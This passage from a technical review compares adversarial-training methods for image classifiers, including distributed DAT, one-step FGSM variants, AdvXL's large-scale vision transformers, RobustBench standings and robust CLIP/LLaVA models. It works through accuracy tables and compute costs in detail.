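| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 136 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 191 |

N-FGSM (2022) starts from stronger random noise than Fast AT. LIET (2025) removes information about the correct label from the attack, much as Kurakin and colleagues did to avoid label leaking. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, LIET matches PGD training and is 2.5 times as fast on the same hardware. DAT-PGD's speedup is only slightly larger, 3.1 times, with six times the hardware. With Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient penalty, training on Tiny-ImageNet takes 599 minutes, longer than PGD training.

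Weight averaging is important to these results. Without it, PGD training reached only 44.33% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the newer one-step methods would appear to beat PGD easily.

Closer to ImageNet scale, Teymourian and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the 1,000 classes. Their budget was 8/255, four times DAT's:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
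|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 57.26% | 18.56% |

AAER penalizes training examples on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, a sign that the one-step attack is failing. Plain FGSM collapses completely, so the good results of one-step training at 2/255 may not hold at larger perturbation budgets. SORA beats the other methods by more in clean accuracy than in robust accuracy.

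Robust training on full ImageNet can also start from an existing model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) does this with CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. Training the smaller model on ImageNet took about ten hours on one A100 GPU. The larger one took about six days on four A100s, or about 576 GPU-hours. This is almost the same as DAT-PGD's 588, though on newer GPUs. Neither CLIP figure includes the computation used to train the original models.

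### DAT with unlabelled images

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, using 12 machines with one GPU each. Unlabelled images can contribute to robustness if another model first predicts their labels, or if the loss penalizes the network for changing its prediction when an attack perturbs the image.

With a total batch of 1,536, DAT-PGD trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 to 89.37% clean accuracy and 58.35% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 89.69% and 59.53% for small-batch training of the same architecture. Distribution therefore seems to lower robust accuracy by about 1.2 points here, similar to the 1.4-point drop on ImageNet. An epoch took 1,020 seconds, including 302 for communication, but there is no single-machine time to compare this with, so the speed-up can't be calculated.

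A smaller ResNet-18, trained with a batch size of 24,576, reached 45.23% under AutoAttack, which is low for a network with so much additional data. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a ResNet-18 trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 alone reached 44.33%, or 50.49% with weight averaging. The training recipes differ, so the batch size may not be the only cause, but it allows only about 22 weight updates per epoch of 550,000 images, compared with about 360 for the Wide ResNet.

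### Certified robustness

DAT also helps with training that needs many copies of each image. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and chooses the most common label. If that label is common enough, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation shorter than some length r can change it. The limit is on the perturbation's overall length, not the change to each pixel, so the guarantee covers a different set of perturbations from the ℓ∞ ball. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with such a guarantee.

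During training, the network also learns from several noisy copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues used 20 copies with DAT and two in the single-machine baseline. On CIFAR-10, with a noise level of 0.25, the results were:

| Length r | 2 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.10 | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| 0.20 | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| 0.30 | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.50 | 49.8% | 51.4% |

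The gains are consistent but small for ten times as many copies. They show that more copies help, which distribution makes practical, but not whether distribution itself affects accuracy. Testing that would require a single-machine run with 20 copies, even if it were slow.

### Three runs and one small budget

Each of DAT's accuracy figures is the mean of three runs, which is enough to establish only the large differences. The variation between runs is about 0.5 points for DAT-PGD and 1.5 for FGSM training. If these are standard deviations, the difference between the two methods' mean robust accuracies has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Single-machine Fast AT leads DAT-PGD by 2.3 points under PGD, which is probably a real difference, but its 1.1-point lead under AutoAttack could easily be due to chance. The 4.8-point gap in clean accuracy is more convincing.

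Three runs can also miss an occasional collapse. If one run in ten collapses, all three will succeed 73% of the time. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a one-step method called ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is roughly what two runs at 47% and one at 3% would give.

The small budget matters even more for the choice between one-step and multi-step attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks with several budgets and numbers of attack steps, and DAT stayed close to single-machine training throughout. But they trained every ImageNet network with a budget of 2/255, where one step is often enough. With a larger budget, FGSM training could lose more robustness or collapse, while PGD training might need more steps, which would also improve DAT's speed-up. The ImageNet experiments therefore don't test larger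 training budgets, where distributed PGD training should have its greatest advantage.

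## How robust do ImageNet models become with far more computing and data?

DAT-PGD reached 36.04% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255. A later and much larger run reached 71.0% under attack with a budget of 4/255, which is higher than DAT-PGD's accuracy on clean images.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the larger model and call their method AdvXL. Its networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter indicates the network's size (B for base, then L, H and g) and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. Computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches. An image 224 pixels wide has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so halving its width to 112 pixels leaves 49 patches and cuts the computing to about a quarter.

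### How AdvXL trains a model

AdvXL spends most of its training on small images and weak attacks:

1. In pre-training, the network sees a very large number of images, 112 or 84 pixels wide, with perturbations from one or two PGD steps.
2. In fine-tuning, it trains on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide against three-step PGD. This stage covers 38.4 million images, or 30 epochs, which is as many as DAT's whole run.
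3. The largest models then get five more epochs on images 336 pixels wide.

The larger runs pre-train on pictures from the web, which have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL handles captions as OpenAI's CLIP does. A network called the text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. The image encoder learns to give each image an embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions in the batch. The attack perturbs the image to make this matching fail.

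Training updates only the image encoder. The text encoder was pretrained in the ordinary way and stays frozen, so it adds little computation. Its size also barely affects robust accuracy, which was 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3% for a ViT-L with three text encoders of different sizes.

The matching loss makes it harder for each worker to attack its images independently. Half of AdvXL's loss measures how well each caption matches its own image compared with all the other images in the batch, so perturbing one image also affects the loss for other captions. Workers must therefore either attack using only their own share of the batch or exchange image embeddings after every attack step. An embedding typically has about a thousand numbers, so the exchange would be small, but the workers would have to wait for one another. The main paper doesn't specify which option AdvXL uses.

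### What small images and weak attacks cost

To test the shortcuts, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone and changed one setting at a time. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD and a budget of 4/255. The first comparison covers ways of giving the network less to process in pre-training. Every version went through the same kind of fine-tuning afterwards:

| Images in pre-training | Relative computing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
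|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block of patches, a quarter of the image | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| A random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking images works better than removing patches, presumably because a small image still shows the whole object. At 112 pixels, the network loses 2.0 points of robust accuracy and 2.5 points of clean accuracy.

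The computing column seems to cover only pre-training. Fine-tuning uses 15% as many images, but each has four times as many patches and needs twice as many passes, so it takes about 1.2 times as much computing as pre-training at 112 pixels. Wang, Li and colleagues give a figure of about 60%, which seems to leave out the extra attack steps. Across both stages, the 112-pixel version needs roughly 40% as much computing as the full-size version.

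Fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of the network trained on 112-pixel images from 68.5% to 73.0% and its robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using the same amount of computing for more pre-training instead gave much worse results.

Most of this 13.2-point gain comes from the larger images and not from the stronger attack. When the researchers fine-tuned at 224 pixels with only one attack step, robust accuracy was already 50.6%. Two steps gave 52.3% and three gave 52.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. In pre-training, stronger attacks gained nothing at all:

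| PGD steps in pre-training | Relative computing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

This agrees with the suggestion in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* that weak attacks are good enough early in training. The network trained only on one-step attacks in both stages avoided catastrophic overfitting, even with twice DAT's budget, since it kept 50.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. However, AdvXL also uses heavy data augmentation, such as blending two training images into one, which may have helped prevent this overfitting.

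### The record model

For their largest runs, Wang, Li and colleagues pre-trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion images with captions. The networks processed 5.12 billion images in this stage, so they saw each picture about four times. The table compares the results with the best earlier models, all under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Model | Training data | Computing (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
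|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 5.3 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The ViT-g has 1.01 billion parameters. Its robust accuracy is 11.4 points above the earlier record, and it used 12 times as much computing as the model that set that record. The paper's code page, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), provides the weights of both AdvXL models and scripts for repeating the attacks, so anyone with enough hardware can check the scores.

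The computing figures appear to count only forward passes. By the same method, DAT-PGD's run took about 0.08 × 10¹⁹ operations, since a ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion for each forward pass on one image. The ViT-g therefore took about 800 times as many operations. Wang, Li and colleagues say training at this scale takes thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days (TPUs are Google's machine-learning processors). DAT-PGD took about 25 GPU-days.

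They also estimate that full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computing. Counting patches and passes gives a figure nearer to nine times. With 14-pixel patches, an image 224 pixels wide has about seven times as many patches as one 84 pixels wide, and three attack steps need four passes instead of three. Even by this lower figure, the full version would take about 100 times the computing of the earlier record.

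The gain extends to kinds of perturbation not used in training. One test limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. The ViT-g scored 70.4% on it, while the best earlier model trained on per-pixel attacks scored 56.2%. Another test limits the sum of all the changes, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot. The ViT-g scored 46.7% on that test, compared with 33.8%. These gains make it less likely that the model has merely adapted to one attack.

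### Data, model size and training length

The record run changed several things at once, but smaller runs separate some of them. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. ImageNet-21K is a larger relative of ImageNet with about 13 million labelled images, and LAION-400M is a web collection of 400 million:

| Model | Data besides ImageNet | Images in pre-training | Computing (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
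|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
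| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The effect of a larger model depends on the data. On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computing and added 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K, the same change added 2.2 points, even though the ViT-H trained on smaller images. (It also faced one more attack step in pre-training, but that made no difference for the ViT-B.)

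More varied images help even without longer training. Replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K raised the ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points, with the number of images processed in training, including repeats, held at 256 million. Tripling the length of pre-training then added 2.2 points. Longer training had brought diminishing gains in early tests on ImageNet alone, so the new images seem to make the extra training worthwhile.

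The largest gain in robust accuracy in the table, 7.7 points, is between the two ViT-H runs with extra data. DataComp-1B has 100 times as many different images as ImageNet-21K, and the run that used it also trained on 6.5 times as many images in total, counting repeats. No experiment separates these two causes. The datasets also differ in that ImageNet-21K has class labels, while DataComp-1B has captions.

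Computing grew by a factor of 77 from the first row to the last, and robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points, or about 2.5 points per doubling of computing. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of saturation. But this rate applies only when data, model and training length grow together. One of the two record models used 1.6 times as much computing as the other on the same images, and its robust accuracy was 1.2 points higher, with no gain in clean accuracy. Each setting has only one reported score, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

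### Architecture

The other leading networks on ImageNet are ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a modernised design, and Swin, a transformer that compares patches only within small windows. Wang, Li and colleagues trained ConvNeXt with their own two-stage method to compare it with ViT:

| Training data | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, base size | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet and LAION-400M, large size | 62.2% | 58.5% |

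ConvNeXt is ahead by 1.7 points in the small run but behind by 3.7 in the large one, so rankings from ImageNet-sized experiments may not hold at larger scale. Swin does not fit the method without changes to its design, because with images 112 pixels wide its last stage has a 3 by 3 grid of positions, smaller than the 7 by 7 window in which it compares positions.

Smaller design changes can matter as much as the choice between families. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed the network's first layers, called the stem. They replaced the standard ViT stem, which turns each patch into numbers in a single step, with several small, overlapping convolutions that reduce the image gradually. The new stem raised a small ViT's robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.0% to 48.1%, but a small ConvNeXt gained only 0.9 points. Both networks gained at least ten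 points when the perturbation's overall length was limited instead.

The size of the test images also affects the score. One ConvNeXt-L from Singh and colleagues scored 57.7% under AutoAttack with images 224 pixels wide and 59.4% with images 320 pixels wide, without any further training. AdvXL's record models were trained at 336 pixels in their last stage. The ViT-H scored 68.2% under 20-step PGD before that stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack, a harder test, after it. Resolution therefore probably accounts for a few of the 11.4 points by which AdvXL beat the earlier record.

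### The RobustBench standings in 2026

The RobustBench model collection, which Croce and colleagues maintain, does not include AdvXL, though the full leaderboard contains a few more models than the collection. In May 2026, these were its leading ImageNet entries at 4/255:

| Model | Date of paper | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L with MIMIR | December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
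| Swin-L | February 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L with an operator added after training | June 2024 | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L and Swin-L combined | August 2024 | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L | February 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% |

*MIMIR* adds a pre-training stage in which the network sees perturbed images with parts hidden and learns to reconstruct pictures. A penalty limits how much information about the perturbed image the network's internal representation keeps. The method leads the second entry by 0.12 points, or six images if both were tested on the usual 5,000. The best score in this collection has therefore hardly changed since February 2023. AdvXL's lead over that score is far too large to be due to chance.

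The same list shows how much the training recipe matters when the network stays the same or nearly so:

| Network | Lower entry | Higher entry |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.24% (Fast AT, 2020) | 34.96% (2020) |
| ViT-B | 34.40% (2022) | 54.66% (2023, with the new stem) |
| Swin-B | 38.30% (2022) | 56.16% (2023) |

The two Swin-B networks differ by 18 points, which is more than the whole gain in AdvXL's scaling table, although the tests are not the same. If the new stem affects ViT-B about as much as it affects the smaller ViT, it explains only a small part of the difference between the ViT-B entries. The high Swin and ConvNeXt entries from February 2023 used 300 epochs of training, while DAT used 30. The low robust accuracy of DAT's ResNet-50 therefore reflects a short training run and an old recipe as well as a small network, and is weak evidence about the limits of ImageNet training.

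### Synthetic images and scaling laws on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has far more published results, which makes it easier to compare models that differ in only one respect. Most of the best ones use synthetic images from a generator that has itself learned from CIFAR-10. These are scores from the RobustBench table of April 2026, with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
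| ResNet-18 | 100 million | 58.50% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 63.38% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 66.10% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | none | 57.14% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 64.20% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 50 million, from a better generator | 70.69% |
| Wide ResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% |

The first three rows come from the same paper and isolate the effect of model size, a gain of 7.6 points from the smallest network to the largest. Data matters at least as much, since a small ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images beats a Wide ResNet-70-16 trained without any. Image quality also seems to matter, because 50 million images from a better generator gave a higher score than 100 million from an older one. But these rows come from different papers, so other training details may have contributed.

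The record in the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will grow slowly and level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed attacked images to people, and estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. A change of 8 levels per pixel value can alter a 32-by-32-pixel image so much that its original label no longer fits.

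If that is right, flaws in the test partly account for the last ten points on CIFAR-10. The 90% ceiling does not apply to ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is half as large and the images have many more pixels. AdvXL's ViT-g has 83.9% clean accuracy, so its robust accuracy can rise by at most 12.9 points unless its clean accuracy improves too.

Small gains at the top of the RobustBench table may not be real. One entry adds an operator to the record network after training, which seemed to raise its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the operator reduced the score to 73.10%, below the original network's. Larger models and more data do not hide gradients as the operator does, so there is less reason to doubt scores like AdvXL's on these grounds.

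### Adversarial training for models that read captions

AdvXL uses captions for training, but fine-tunes its models to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a robust CLIP model that keeps its general abilities. These include zero-shot classification, in which the model classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of the class names, without training on the labels.

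Earlier robust CLIP models took OpenAI's finished model and trained it briefly on perturbed ImageNet pictures. The new model, ΔCLIP, trains its image encoder on perturbed images from the start, again with DataComp-1B and a frozen text encoder. Half of the captions come from the web, and a language model wrote the rest. Training has three stages:

| Stage | Image width | PGD steps | Budget | Images |
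|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a section of one of Google's computing clusters. The 512 is the number of cores, and each chip has two, so the training used 256 chips for a total of about 43,000 chip-hours, compared with 588 GPU-hours for DAT-PGD.

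The next table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's original and with TeCoA and FARE, two of the briefly retrained versions. The robust scores come from two Auto-PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255 on 1,000 images. Stanford Cars is a collection of photographs of car models:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Cars, clean | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
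| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

OpenAI's model learned from 400 million images and still has no resistance to these attacks, so a large and varied data set does not help unless the training is adversarial. TeCoA and FARE do fairly well on ImageNet but lose most of their robustness on cars. The researchers suspect that brief training on ImageNet made those models overfit to it. This is plausible because ΔCLIP's advantage is usually much larger on other data sets than on ImageNet. Satellite photographs are an exception, with 5.0% robust accuracy for ΔCLIP and 11.1% for FARE.

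The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the other three and takes in larger images than TeCoA and FARE. It was also trained on more data, and its last training stage used a larger attack budget. A fair test would start with an ordinary CLIP model of the same size, trained on DataComp-1B, and briefly retrain it.

The second defence applies to LLaVA, a system that connects an image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures. Here the attack perturbs the picture so that the language model predicts the wrong next word, and training teaches it to give the right one anyway. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of such questions:

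| Image encoder and training | Clean | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP and adversarial training of LLaVA at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Adversarial training of the whole system adds little at the smaller budget and 11.3 points at the larger one, and it lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points. When the researchers tried the second defence with an ordinary CLIP encoder, training failed completely. The second stage is also fairly small, taking 32 GPUs a day and a half, or about 1,150 GPU-hours. A group that starts from the published encoder could therefore repeat it with twice DAT-PGD's GPU time.

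The doubly trained model also resists attackers who want a particular answer. With a budget of 16/255, they made it produce a chosen sentence in 3.3% of attempts, compared with 65.0% for the system with FARE and 100% for the one with OpenAI's CLIP. This test used only 60 attempts per model. At that budget, parts of the target sentence began to appear as visible writing in the perturbed pictures, so the attack was closer to adding text than to making invisible changes.

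### Which parts of DAT did the larger runs keep?

AdvXL and *Double Visual Defense* both perturb training images with a few steps of PGD, as DAT-PGD does, and spread the work over many processors. But neither the main AdvXL paper nor the training details of *Double Visual Defense* mention layerwise adaptive learning rates or gradient compression.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained on ImageNet and ImageNet-21K using AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately, with a short warm-up. On web images they followed a published recipe for ordinary CLIP training. The closest they came to a layerwise learning rate was in the second stage of *Double Visual Defense*, where the image encoder learns at one twentieth of the base rate. That ratio stays fixed regardless of the length of the weights.

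AdvXL's training runs may have worked without LAMB because they were so long. The main AdvXL paper gives no batch size, but even with 32,768 images per batch, pre-training on 5.12 billion images would take about 156,000 updates, compared with DAT's 12,500. Large batches should do little harm over that many updates.

Switching to ViTs also avoids the problems that batch normalisation causes in distributed adversarial training, because ViTs use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image.

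Gradient compression would bring little benefit on a TPU cluster, whose internal network is much faster than DAT's 1-gigabit Ethernet. On slow connections, AdvXL would need compression more than DAT does, because small images reduce the computing per step without shrinking the gradient. In pre-training, AdvXL's ViT-g uses each weight about 110 times per image, counting all three passes, while DAT-PGD's ResNet-50 uses each weight about 800 times on average.

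If DAT's six machines pre-trained the ViT-g with 512 images each, at the same arithmetic speed as before, a step would take about 13 seconds of computing. The gradient has a billion entries, or 4 GB, and exchanging it by ring all-reduce over Ethernet would take about 54 seconds, so the machines would spend four fifths of their time waiting. With 16-bit gradients, the exchange would still take 27 seconds. PowerSGD could shorten it much further, since most of a transformer's weights are in large matrices, but neither project tested whether this compression would preserve robust accuracy.
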